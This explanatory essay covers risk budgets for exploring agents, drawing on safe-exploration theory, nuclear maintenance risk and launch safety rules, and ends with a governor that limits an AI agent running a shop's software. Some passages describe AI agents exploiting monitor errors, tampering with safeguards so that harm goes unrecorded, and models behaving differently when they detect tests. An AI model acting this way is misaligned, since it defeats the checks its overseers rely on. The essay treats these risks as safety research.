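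A learner can manage without a mentor if it starts with reliable overestimates of danger. Suppose it can check an action before taking it, perhaps in a simulation or by asking people to label the risk, but earns nothing in any round it spends checking. Ideally, it checks each action with a probability proportional to the action's risk, up to 100%. Suppose also that its initial estimates of these probabilities are never too low and add up to at most a fixed multiple of their true total, and that one action is always free of risk. A standard bandit algorithm can then, with high probability, limit both its regret and its number of checks over $T$ rounds to the order of $T^{5/6}$, however bad the catastrophe would be. A risk budget also needs such overestimates, but they are not available for an untried action.

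### Agents that try everything

An agent could also explore out of curiosity until it has nothing left to learn. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) examine the consequences for agents that are guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal. In any environment that a computer program could describe, such an agent eventually does as well as possible from its current situation. This guarantee is weak because an agent stuck in a trap still satisfies it by doing as well as it can there.

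Suppose such an agent has pressed a button five times and nothing has happened. Some possible environment matches everything it has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the sixth press. The agent must do well in that environment too, so it has to press again. The same argument applies after every later press. If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 presses and no chance of surviving an endless series.

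The theorem covers any event, including a catastrophe for other people. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, so that the agent no longer has any recognisable opportunity to cause it. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it has lost access to everything that could destroy it, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities to reach that state.

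The proof assumes that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. But the three main designs with this guarantee try everything even if that assumption fails. Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can always get from any state to any other, which rules out traps.

An agent that weighs the value of information can decide to stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 in every round. A second action either gives a reward of 1 from some unknown round onwards or never gives any. After trying the second action without success in round 100, the agent believes there is a 1 in 103 chance that it will ever give a reward. Given how heavily the agent discounts the future, trying again is worth at most 0.455 per round, so it stays with the familiar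 action. It may miss a better action for ever, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable if exploring can be fatal.

The agent Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to hand control to the mentor when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control approaches zero. The proof is for an idealised agent whose initial beliefs give some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy.

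Cohen and colleagues also explain why having people veto dangerous actions may be less safe than having them choose the actions. A person might never carry out a long, unfamiliar sequence of steps, yet fail to recognise its danger when a machine proposes it.

### Three million clean trials

An operator who has neither a mentor nor a theory can still count. Suppose $n$ independent trials of an action cause no catastrophe. If the true risk is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest risk that still gives a clean record a 5% chance satisfies

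$$(1-p)^n=0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and $3/n$ is the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk. Drug researchers use it for side effects they haven't seen. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller's possible effects on the liver. With 1,250 patients and no liver problems, the researchers could have been 95% confident that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

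A small study gives a high upper bound on risk even for a very safe drug. If a side effect affects 1 person in 100,000, a trial of 300 people will almost certainly find no cases, but the upper bound under the rule of three is still 1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that using the rule to classify side effects can make some of them look more common than they are. Overestimating risk in this way is a safe error when setting a risk charge.

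Failing to notice harm makes an action look safer than it is. When no harm has been reported, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If a study detects only half of the events, the upper bound on the risk doubles from $3/n$ to $6/n$. A two-year study of any size will miss a harm that takes ten years to appear.

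Showing that a risk is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million clean trials. If the true risk were exactly 1 in a million, those trials would cause at least one catastrophe with a probability of

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{3{,}000{,}000}\approx 95\%$$

Ruling out a risk with 95% confidence takes as many trials as would cause the event with 95% probability if the risk were real, because both figures come from the same equation. The operator could run 3 million trials within a 1% risk budget only if the true risk per trial were at most 1 in 300 million, which is 300 times lower than the 1 in a million that the trials could establish.

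A 5% chance that the bound is too low is also large compared with a 1% budget. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% requires about 14 million trials instead of 3 million. The trials must be independent, so running the same program 3 million times with the same input counts as one trial.

### Choosing a record for a new action

An untried action has no record, so the operator has to estimate its risk from similar actions, and the estimate depends on which actions count as similar. Suppose the operator must decide whether to let an AI system delete a large database. The system has taken 30,000 actions without a catastrophe, which gives an upper bound of 0.01% on the risk. But only 300 of them were deletions, which gives a bound of 1%, and none involved a database this large, which gives no useful bound. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the reference class problem.

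Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, raises a related objection that applies even if everyone agrees on the right reference class. Suppose national records show one serious accident per million hours of dog walking, and the owner of a pit bull wants to know the risk of her own walks. The breed and the crowded streets may raise it, while her experience, the dog's good nature and the lead may lower it. She knows that all of these matter, but has no data on how large most of the effects are.

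The dog owner could keep searching for studies, which may take more time than any owner has, or she could guess. In Burri's example, she multiplies the average risk by 10 for the breed and by 2 for the streets, then divides by 5 for experience, 2 for temperament and 2 for the lead. These guesses happen to cancel, so she ends up with the average. If the breed really multiplies the risk by 1,000, her answer is 100 times too low. Burri thinks that a careful expert in this position would decline to give a figure, and that moral rules about risk should not depend on such a figure.

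Her examples are everyday activities with plenty of records, so the objection is even stronger for an action nobody has tried. But it applies mainly to exact figures, and a risk charge only has to be an upper bound. Burri accepts that a bound is sometimes available. An experienced owner who walks a friendly Labrador on a lead in the countryside differs from the average only in ways that make her safer, so she can use the average as an upper bound. The pit bull's owner can't, because some of her differences raise the risk. The operator of the AI system can't either if the database is larger than any before but has a better backup.

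### Why selected actions are riskier

A correct risk estimate can become too low once someone uses it to choose actions. In an example from Wang, half of an agent's candidate actions are harmless, and each of the others causes a catastrophe with probability $2r$. A monitor that cannot tell them apart reports a risk of $r$ for every action, which is right on average. But the agent sees a signal that identifies the dangerous half and proposes only those actions, so each proposed action has a risk of $2r$. If $r$ is 0.1%, a governor with a risk budget of 1% will authorise ten of them, with a total risk of about 2%.

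This filtering can happen without bad intent, because agents often pass on difficult or suspicious cases. Wang warns that a chain of agents can repeat it at every level. If each of five levels passes on only the riskier half of what it receives, the risk of the final action can be up to 32 times the average. The monitor's original accuracy is then a poor guide to its accuracy on the requests that reach the governor.

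Selection is also a problem when a careful agent chooses among equally dangerous plans. If the monitor's estimates are commonly wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, an agent that picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk will tend to pick one whose risk the monitor has badly underestimated. The table assumes that the errors, measured in powers of ten, follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

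| Plans compared | Typical underestimate for the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 10 | 35-fold |
| 100 | 320-fold |
| 1,000 | 1,700-fold |

If every plan has a true risk of 1%, the safest-looking of 100 plans appears to have a risk of about 0.003%. This underestimate is smaller if the plans differ in risk, because a low estimate then partly reflects a lower true risk. It grows as the agent searches more widely, so a monitor that works for a weak planner may fail for a strong one. This complicates Wang's advice to search broadly in a sandbox before taking an irreversible action, because the risk counted against the budget for the chosen action should rise with the number of alternatives the agent compared.

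A cap on estimated risk still allows dangerous plans that the monitor wrongly rates as safe. Some of these may offer the highest rewards, so an agent that seeks reward has a further reason to find the monitor's mistakes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that tampers with its safeguards by steering towards unusual states in which the system records no harm even though harm has occurred.

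### One flaw behind many actions

Clean trials and multiple safety checks provide less assurance if the same flaw can affect them all. As with agents that all run on one flawed model, the chance of a shared flaw sets a floor under the total risk. If the flaw is present with probability $\gamma$ and then certain to cause a catastrophe, and all other causes together have a risk of $R$, Wang gives the total as

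$$\gamma+(1-\gamma)R$$

With a $\gamma$ of 1%, cutting $R$ from 0.1% to 0.001% lowers the total only from 1.099% to 1.001%.

Repeated testing may not find a flaw that appears only under untested conditions. Suppose a fault appears only when two copies of a program run at once, and engineers test one copy at a time. After 3 million clean trials, they would know a great deal about how single copies behave but still wouldn't know about the fault.

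Monitors can share flaws as well. If three monitors each miss 1% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, all three miss only one dangerous action in a million. If their common training data causes all three to miss the same 0.5%, they miss at least one in 200, which is 5,000 times as many. Agreement among the monitors is then weak evidence that an action is safe.

### Charging more than the likely risk

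Since a charge only has to be an upper bound, an operator can meet many of these objections by deliberately charging too much.

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to calculate such a bound. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the evidence equally well, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which one. Taking the average of their predictions could hide a correct warning from a minority. Taking the highest predicted risk would always be safe, but a single far-fetched theory could then block everything. They therefore weigh each theory's prediction by how plausible the evidence makes it, and select the theory $\tau$ with the largest product:

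$$P(\tau\mid D)\times P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau,D)$$

Here $D$ is the evidence so far and $x$ is the proposed action in its context. The charge is the probability of harm according to the selected theory, without the weighting. Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Plausibility | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.001% | 0.0009% |
| B | 9% | 0.1% | 0.009% |
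| C | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

Theory C has the largest product, so the charge is 50% and the governor refuses the action. The weighted average of the predictions is about 0.5%, which is 100 times too low if C is right. If further evidence cuts C's plausibility to 0.01%, its product falls to 0.005%. Theory B then has the largest product, and the charge drops to 0.1%.

For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough evidence the charge is at least as high as the true risk, but the proof doesn't establish how much evidence is enough. Their other bounds hold only with a certain probability, and tightening a bound generally makes it less likely to hold. In practice, a machine could also only approximate the plausibility of each theory.

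The true theory must also be among the candidates, and nobody can check this directly. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15. Their estimate was too low because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. If all their theories shared that assumption, no weighting of them would have given the right yield.

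Conservative bounds are easiest to find when the new action differs from a well-recorded one only in ways that make it safer, as with the Labrador. They can also be found when a mentor has shown the same action in a similar situation, if someone knows how quickly the danger can change. In other cases, the means to cause the catastrophe are absent. For example, a laboratory that holds no live pathogens can't release one, whatever mistakes its staff make.

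Engineers can also put an upper limit on a very small risk if the catastrophe requires several safeguards to fail together. Suppose there are three, and each fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Checking this takes about 3,000 tests of each safeguard without a failure, or 9,000 in all. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is below one in a billion, which engineers could not confirm with any feasible number of trials of the whole system. They can test one safeguard while the others remain in place, so the tests need not risk the catastrophe. But a single cause that disables all three once in 100,000 uses would make the true risk at least 10,000 times that limit.

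If the operator charges each action at 100 times its true risk, the budget allows only a hundredth as many actions. If a plausible theory predicts that a powerful action unlike any before it would cause disaster, the charge may exceed the whole budget. The governor then has to refuse the action, and people can lower the charge only by studying the action without taking it. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not run a trial, so they calculated how fast such a reaction would lose energy and concluded that it would die out.

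## Catastrophic risk run as a budget: nuclear maintenance and rocket launches

Nuclear plant operators and rocket companies already estimate how much risk to count against a budget when an action could end in disaster. Before an American nuclear plant takes a pump out of service, its operator estimates how much the repair adds to the chance of damaging the reactor's core. Before a launch, a rocket company estimates how many people the rocket could injure. Both calculate these figures from the chances that smaller parts will fail, because they can't cause accidents to measure the risk directly.

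### How a repair adds to the risk

Core damage means that the nuclear fuel overheats and breaks down, usually because cooling has failed. Plants have backup equipment, so several things must go wrong together. Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once in 30 years on average. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails 2.5% of the time, and the core is damaged if neither works. If the generators fail independently, the yearly rate of core damage from this cause is

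$$\tfrac{1}{30} \times 0.025 \times 0.025 \approx 0.00002$$

While one generator is in pieces for repair, only the other protects the core:

$$\tfrac{1}{30} \times 0.025 \approx 0.0008$$

The rate is 40 times higher, but only until the repair is finished. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore multiplies the increase by the time it lasts. The formula in the NRC's *Technical Basis for Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026) is

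$$\text{added probability} = \text{increase in yearly rate} \times \frac{\text{hours}}{8{,}760}$$

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. A three-day repair of the generator adds about 7 in a million to the probability of core damage. That figure is the risk charge for the repair.

### Accumulated and instantaneous thresholds

American nuclear plants sort repairs by how much risk each one adds, following the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2015), known as NUMARC 93-01. The guideline has a second scale for the risk of a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate.

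| Added probability of core damage | Added probability of a large early release | Advice to the plant |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 in a million | below 1 in 10 million | use normal work controls |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | take extra precautions |
| above 1 in 100,000 | above 1 in a million | do not normally enter voluntarily |

The thresholds for a release are ten times stricter because core damage doesn't always harm the public. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half the core melted, but the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. The NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) endorsed a later edition of the guideline, and the NRC's 2026 manual gives the same bands for core damage.

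The 2015 guideline also sets a threshold for the risk at any moment. If the plant's total rate of core damage would exceed 1 in 1,000 per year during the work, the operator should think carefully before starting, keep the work very short and understand exactly what is causing the risk.

Each kind of threshold limits risks that the other would allow. An increase of 1 in 10,000 per year can stay below the instantaneous threshold, but over a year it adds ten times the upper accumulated limit. A repair that raises the rate to 1 in 10 per year would add less than 1 in a million if it took five minutes, but about 57 in a million if a bolt jammed and it took five hours. The instantaneous threshold protects the plant against mistakes about how long dangerous work will take.

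These thresholds are less binding than the risk budgets in the theory. According to the NRC's manual, the underlying regulation requires operators to assess and manage maintenance risk but doesn't prohibit it. Most plants either ban work above the upper threshold or allow it only with the plant manager's written permission and extensive precautions.

The allowance also resets with each job. Fifty repairs that each add 0.9 in a million to the risk would together add 45 in a million, though each would need only normal controls. The Nuclear Energy Institute advises plants to consider checking their combined risk if they routinely enter the higher bands, but a plant doing only these repairs would never enter them. Separate targets for equipment reliability and availability limit the total only indirectly.

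### One outage from start to finish

An illustrative case in the NRC's manual shows how a plant can overspend without noticing. The operator plans to take several pieces of safety equipment out of service for up to 100 hours, including an emergency generator and a heat exchanger that helps to cool the reactor. The calculated increase in the rate of core damage is 0.000876 per year, so the planned charge is

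$$0.000876 \times \frac{100}{8{,}760} = 0.00001$$

or 1 in 100,000, right at the upper threshold.

The calculation leaves out other work on the site. One crew is working on breakers and relays in the switchyard, which connects the plant to the grid. Another is maintaining a battery system in the remaining set of safety equipment. Contractors are using cranes near the switchyard, where an accident could cut off grid power. Missing parts and paperwork then extend the job by 18 hours.

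| | As planned | As it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 100 hours | 118 hours |
| Increase in the yearly rate | 0.000876 | 0.00609 |
| Added probability of core damage | 10 in a million | 82 in a million |

At the planned rate, the 18-hour delay would have raised the risk charged to the budget only from 10 to about 12 in a million. Most of the excess came from the work that the operator left out, which multiplied the rate by seven. At the true rate, the plant reached the upper threshold after about 14 hours and was also well above the instantaneous threshold.

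The NRC penalises the operator for underestimating the risk, even if no accident follows, and grades the mistake by how much risk the operator failed to count. An inspector starts with the true risk of 82 in a million, then subtracts the 10 in a million that the operator had calculated and another 1 in a million because plants need no special precautions below that level. The remaining 71 in a million makes the mistake a "Yellow" finding, the second most serious of four colours.

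Precautions can reduce the grade. The inspector divides the risk by about three if the operator took one or two of the recognised kinds, and by ten if it took three or more. These divisors are conventions, because the NRC can't readily measure how much a safety briefing or a stock of spare parts reduces the risk. In the example the operator took no precautions, so the finding stays Yellow.

### When the allowance runs out

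Some plants use the calculation to decide how long a reactor may run with broken equipment. In a standard example in the NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, the operator has seven days to repair a failed subsystem before it must begin shutting down the reactor. A plant with an approved programme may use the risk to calculate a longer repair time, up to 30 days.

Under the industry's method, the time allowed for a repair ends when the added probability of core damage reaches 1 in 100,000 (10 in a million), or sooner if the risk of a release reaches its own limit. If a broken pump raises the rate of core damage by 0.0002 per year, the core-damage limit allows about 18 days. After ten days, the added probability has reached 5.5 in a million. If a second failure then raises the increase to 0.0009 per year, the remaining 4.5 in a million lasts 44 hours. When the time runs out, the operator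 must shut down the reactor.

If the pump raised the rate by only 0.0001 per year, the calculation would allow more than 36 days for the repair, but the fixed limit would still cap it at 30 days. The cap reduces the plant's reliance on a low estimate that may be wrong.

### Three limits on a launch

For rockets, the American rule is 14 CFR 450.101, which eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the government's online text of the regulations, sets out. A casualty is a death or a serious injury. The main limits for members of the public are:

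- The expected number of casualties among all of them must not exceed 1 in 10,000 per launch.
- No individual may face more than a 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty.
- If a foreseeable failure would cause more than 1 in 1,000 expected casualties once it happened, the operator must be able to abort the flight or show that the rocket is reliable enough.

The third limit is on conditional expected casualties, the average number of people hurt if the failure occurs, however unlikely that failure is. The rule also sets limits for aircraft, critical equipment and people working at neighbouring launch sites.

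Three hypothetical launches show why the rule needs all three limits. The first rocket fails half the time and scatters debris over villages with 10,000 people. The second fails one time in ten near a house with one resident. The third has a 1 in a million chance of falling on a city of a million people, where it would hurt 50.

| Launch | Expected casualties | Highest risk to one person | Expected casualties if it fails |
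|---|---|---|---|
| Villages | 4 in 10,000 (too high) | 4 in 100 million | 8 in 10,000 |
| House | 0.9 in 10,000 | 90 in a million (too high) | 9 in 10,000 |
| City | 0.5 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 billion | 50 (too high without a safeguard) |

The collective limit rules out the launch over the villages, where a small risk to each person adds up. The individual limit protects the resident of the lone house, whose risk adds little to the total. Only the third limit requires extra protection for the city, because 50 casualties multiplied by a tiny probability gives a number that looks acceptable.

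The usual protection is a system that shuts off the engines or destroys the rocket before it can reach a populated area. The operator must work out beforehand when to abort, allowing for the delay before the system acts. The system must also abort if it loses valid tracking data and the rocket could cross a safety limit. If the only rule were a cap on expected casualties, a sufficiently reliable rocket would not need any of these measures.

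The collective limit covers the combined risk from falling debris, toxic gas and distant blast effects, so no hazard has its own budget. But in a 2016 rule, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave launch and reentry separate budgets, and a mission that includes both can use two. The limits also reset with every flight, so 200 launches a year, each at the collective limit, would cause an expected 0.02 casualties a year.

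### Why these budgets work

Engineers can estimate these probabilities because they understand how the equipment fails. A reactor needs cooling, a pump needs electricity, and debris from a broken rocket falls according to known physics. The FAA's *AC 450.101-1B* (2024), a guide to calculating the consequences of launch failures, lists ways a rocket can fail, such as an engine not igniting or not shutting off. Engineers can then work out where the debris might land in each case and who might be there.

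The parts also fail often enough for their failure rates to be measured. By the rule of three, about 120 starts without a failure show with 95% confidence that a generator fails to start no more than 2.5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that a launch has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting anyone would take 30,000 launches without a casualty.

Someone other than the operator also checks the estimates. Peer reviewers examine a plant's risk model, and the NRC then focuses on the model's key assumptions and the weaknesses the reviewers found. When an inspector doubts an estimate for a particular repair, the NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026) allows the agency's own analysts to recalculate it, which makes a convenient underestimate harder to defend.

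That oversight may be weakening. In May 2026 an NRC commissioner told Congress that the agency had lost its most experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. In November the NRC issued a rule narrowing the work of its independent reactor safety committee (The Vanguard USA, *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*, 2026). The rule ends the committee's regular reviews of the NRC's safety research, though it doesn't abolish maintenance inspections.

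Fixed rules limit what the calculation can permit. Since 1995, NRC policy has treated risk calculations as a complement to its existing safety rules. For example, a plant can't use a calculated repair time when every unit that performs a required safety function is out of service, however small the estimated risk. But the calculation is gaining influence, and is central to the NRC's new optional rules for advanced reactors (Campbell, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). In July 2026, the NRC also proposed letting existing plants use numerical risk results to show that a change adds no more than minimal risk (*A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, Nuclear News, 2026).

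A budget also needs someone who can stop the activity. A nuclear plant's operator must shut down the reactor if a repair isn't finished in the allowed time. A launch company must have a safety official with direct access to the mission director, who must address all the official's concerns. There may be no time for discussion in flight, so the abort rules are set before launch.

### The flood that disabled the backups

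The calculation can still greatly underestimate the risk if it omits a cause that disables several safeguards at once. In March 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and its emergency generators started. A tsunami about 14 metres high then overwhelmed defences designed for about 6 metres. Seawater flooded generators and electrical equipment, only one of the site's 13 generators could still supply power, and three reactors melted down.

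In the example with two generators, a flood that disables both generators and the grid connection once every 1,000 years would add 0.001 per year to the core damage rate, nearly 50 times the original estimate.

In 2008 Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, but it did not build defences against one that high. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry later blamed the close relationship between the company and its regulators. The disaster is therefore evidence against weak oversight as well as incomplete models.

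By 2011 the world's power reactors had operated for a combined 14,500 years or so. Five reactors had suffered severe core damage in three major accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. This is about one accident per 4,800 reactor-years, roughly twice the NRC's benchmark for core damage of one per 10,000. Three accidents are too few for a precise estimate, and Chernobyl's design differed greatly from American reactors, but the record gives little reason to treat a calculated rate of one in a million as complete.

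Current American methods also have gaps. The NRC's numerical method for grading maintenance mistakes normally leaves out equipment needed to withstand earthquakes. It also leaves out fires unless someone has analysed them numerically. Inspectors judge mistakes in these areas qualitatively. The NRC warns that its study of a complete nuclear site simplified some technical questions or didn't fully address them.

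Regulators account for some shared causes of failure. If a component fails unexpectedly and the operator doesn't yet know why, its twin may have the same fault. Before extending the repair time, the operator must either raise its estimate of the chance that both fail or take precautions to protect the remaining equipment.

The American industry's main response to Fukushima was FLEX, a strategy based on portable pumps, generators and other emergency equipment. A portable pump can cool a reactor whether a flood, a fire or an unforeseen fault disabled the permanent ones, so it protects against some causes missing from the risk model. This works only if workers can reach the equipment and connect it in time. The NRC found that FLEX and improved pump seals reduced the risk at the plant it studied. If plants use the lower risk estimate to justify longer repairs, they give up part of the extra safety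 margin.

### Numerical limits for AI

AI developers have proposals for numerical risk limits but few of the tools needed to enforce them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that the chance of AI causing human extinction should be at most 1 in 100 million per year. People might accept a risk that low, but there is no established way to check whether a developer meets the limit.

Existing AI rules mostly avoid limiting the probability of a catastrophe. A California law in force since January 2026 defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident, but sets no maximum probability. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to define risk levels by what a model can do. Probability estimates are optional.

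Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended a similar compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Developers would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that to set limits on dangerous capabilities, which are easier to test. The capability limits would guide most decisions until risk estimates became more reliable. This is sensible, but a capability limit can't show how much of a risk budget remains after 1,000 actions.

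*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray et al., 2025) comes closer to an industrial risk calculation. It builds nine models of cyberattacks, divides each attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage, much as engineers trace a reactor accident from one failure to the next. But nuclear plant operators can count how often their generators fail to start, while Barrett and colleagues had to rely on human experts, and on language models simulating experts, to translate test scores into probabilities. Their method makes the assumptions visible and easier to challenge, but it doesn't yet provide a dependable upper bound on the risk.

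AI test results are also harder to use than component data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not continue after release. Component tests don't have this problem, because a generator can't detect that it is being tested. Developers also replace their models often, and a new version may fail in ways the old one did not.

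Outside evaluators can test AI models, but they can't recalculate a developer's risk estimate as the NRC can for a repair, because there is no accepted model of how AI systems fail. The power to stop a model depends on how the developer releases it, since a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall copies others have downloaded.

A risk budget is more practical when an AI system can affect the world only through equipment that engineers already understand. If the system can only propose repair schedules for a nuclear plant, the plant's risk model can estimate how much of the budget each schedule would use. But a system that searches thousands of schedules for the lowest estimate may find one whose risk the model underestimates, such as one that puts a crane beside the switchyard.

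## Limits for an AI agent that explores

An AI agent that maintains an online shop's software can do several kinds of harm, so it needs several kinds of limit. Suppose the agent can spend money on computing, call paid services, edit files that have backups, publish code and contact outsiders. The shop sometimes also needs to delete production data (live customer and order records). The agent is still learning which fixes work, so it often tries things whose effects it can't predict. A governor that the agent can't alter checks each request before it is carried out.

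The owner defines the catastrophe as the permanent loss or public release of the records of the shop's 200,000 customers.

### Sorting the actions

| Action | What decides the limit | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spend money or call a paid service | the shop bears every loss, only the total matters, and the price is known beforehand | harm budget of $200 a day |
| Edit a file that has a backup | staff can undo it, and each mistake is small | harm budget of 60 minutes of repair work a day, with no edit that would take more than 20 minutes to undo |
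| Contact an outsider | nobody can unsend a message, and sparing one person doesn't make up for pestering another | per-event limit: wording that staff have approved, and no message to anyone who has had one in the past week |
| Publish code | strangers can copy it at once, and a leaked password could expose every record | risk charge for each release, from a risk budget of 0.1% a year |
| Delete production data | it could destroy the only copy, and nobody has a reliable upper bound on the risk | prohibition |

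For money, a limit on the total is enough. Before each purchase, the governor sets aside the highest possible price, and afterwards it returns whatever the seller didn't charge, so the agent can't spend more than $200 before the budget refills at midnight. This allows up to $73,000 a year, which the owner has to be able to afford. If the shop runs ten copies of the agent, they all share the same $200.

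Repair work is harder to cap because staff learn how long a bad edit takes to fix only after the agent has made it. If they check each edit before the next one and stop the agent once the day's repairs reach 60 minutes, the last edit can add at most 20 minutes, so the daily total stays under 80. This assumes that restoring the file undoes all the harm. If the agent put a wrong figure in the live price list, customers could buy hundreds of lamps at $1 each before anyone restored it, so the agent may edit only a copy of that list that customers can't see.

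The charge for publishing code is based on the shop's records, which give upper bounds of 1 in 100 on the chance that a release contains a working password, 1 in 100 that a scanner misses it, and 1 in 10 that a human reviewer misses it. If these failures are independent, at most 1 release in 100,000 leaks a password, which is 10 in a million. The owner doubles the charge to 20 in a million because an odd-looking password might fool both the scanner and the reviewer. The doubling is a guess, and the charge is too low if such shared failures leak a password in more than 1 release in 100,000. The yearly budget of 1,000 in a million allows 50 ordinary releases.

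### One day's log

On the morning of this log, earlier releases have used most of the year's risk budget, and 50 in a million remains.

| Time | Request | Governor's decision | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:05 | Rent a test server for at most $80 | allow; the bill is $60 | $140 |
| 09:30 | Edit a file behind the stock report | allow; the edit breaks the report, and staff restore it in 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
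| 11:00 | Delete an old table of orders | refuse | 50 in a million |
| 12:15 | Email a supplier about an invoice | allow | no more messages to this supplier for a week |
| 13:40 | Email the same supplier again | refuse | unchanged |
| 14:00 | Publish a bug fix | allow, after a reviewer approves it | 30 in a million |
| 15:20 | Translate the product pages for $140 | allow | $0 |
| 16:10 | Look up an address for $2 | refuse | $0 |
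| 16:40 | Publish a new login page | refuse, although a reviewer approves it | 30 in a million |

At 11:00 the agent estimates the risk of deleting the table at 2 in a million, and the remaining budget would allow 25 times that. The governor still blocks the deletion, because the prohibition applies before any budget calculation and the agent's estimate isn't an upper bound on the risk. The second email also fails when judged by itself, even though the agent has contacted only one person all day.

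The $2 lookup is the least harmful request in the log. The governor refuses it only because earlier purchases have used up the money.

The login page has a risk charge of 40 in a million, because a mistake there could expose passwords directly, but only 30 in a million remains in the risk budget. A reviewer's approval wouldn't change that, because in Wang's method an approved request goes back through the governor and is charged like any other. Publishing the page in two halves wouldn't help either, since both charges would come out of the same budget. The spending budget resets to $200 at midnight, but the risk budget stays at 30 in a million until the year ends.

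### Letting the agent see its balance

The agent might have skipped part of the translation if it had known it would need $2 later. *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) gives a small example of this problem. An episode lasts ten steps and has a budget of five units. The agent can be in one of two states, and each step in the first state uses one unit. The best plan is to spend five steps in the first state and then leave. An agent that sees only its current state can't tell the fifth step from the sixth, so it has to guess when to leave. *SCPO* adds the running total to what the agent sees, which raises the number of possible states from two to 20.

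The same change makes it possible to cap the realised total in every run, where the usual constraint caps only the average. Wachi and colleagues credit this stricter form to work by Sootla and others in 2022. Their method, Sauté RL (from "safety augmented"), shows the agent the fraction of the budget $B$ that remains. Leaving out discounting, the fraction starts at 1 and falls with each cost $c_t$:

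$$z_0 = 1, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - \frac{c_t}{B}$$

During training, a large penalty replaces the reward whenever $z$ is below zero. Every run that exceeds the budget incurs the penalty, even if the other runs stay well under it. If the penalty is infinite and some policy can stay within the budget, the best policy exceeds it with probability zero. If the penalty is finite, the best policy may still exceed the budget in rare cases where doing so brings a large enough reward.

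None of this protects anyone while the agent is learning, because the agent discovers the penalty by exceeding the budget. Mhamed and Gu reduce early violations with a second model that estimates whether a run will stay within the budget. This model can start by rating every state as unsafe, then become less strict as evidence arrives. Training becomes safer, but early runs can still exceed the limit. The shop's governor caps spending from the first request because it refuses any purchase the agent can't afford, whatever the agent has learned. With that cap in place, the purpose of showing the agent its balance is to help it plan.

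Mhamed and Gu stop counting the total just above the limit because they want the agent to behave the same way however far past the limit it is. As a result, the agent can't distinguish overspending by $1 from overspending by $10,000. That is harmless for purchases the governor can refuse in advance, but it is a poor design for repair work, where the cost becomes known too late.

### Blocking actions and sequences of actions

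The simplest way to enforce a prohibition is a mask, which sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the others. If $A(s)$ is the set of allowed actions in state $s$ and $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, the masked policy is

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \in A(s)} \pi(b \mid s)} \quad \text{for } a \in A(s), \qquad \pi'(a \mid s) = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

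A mask works from the first round, before the agent has learned anything, but it covers only the actions on its list. If the agent can write and run scripts, a script might delete the table as a side effect. The owner gets a stronger guarantee by never giving the agent a password that permits deletion.

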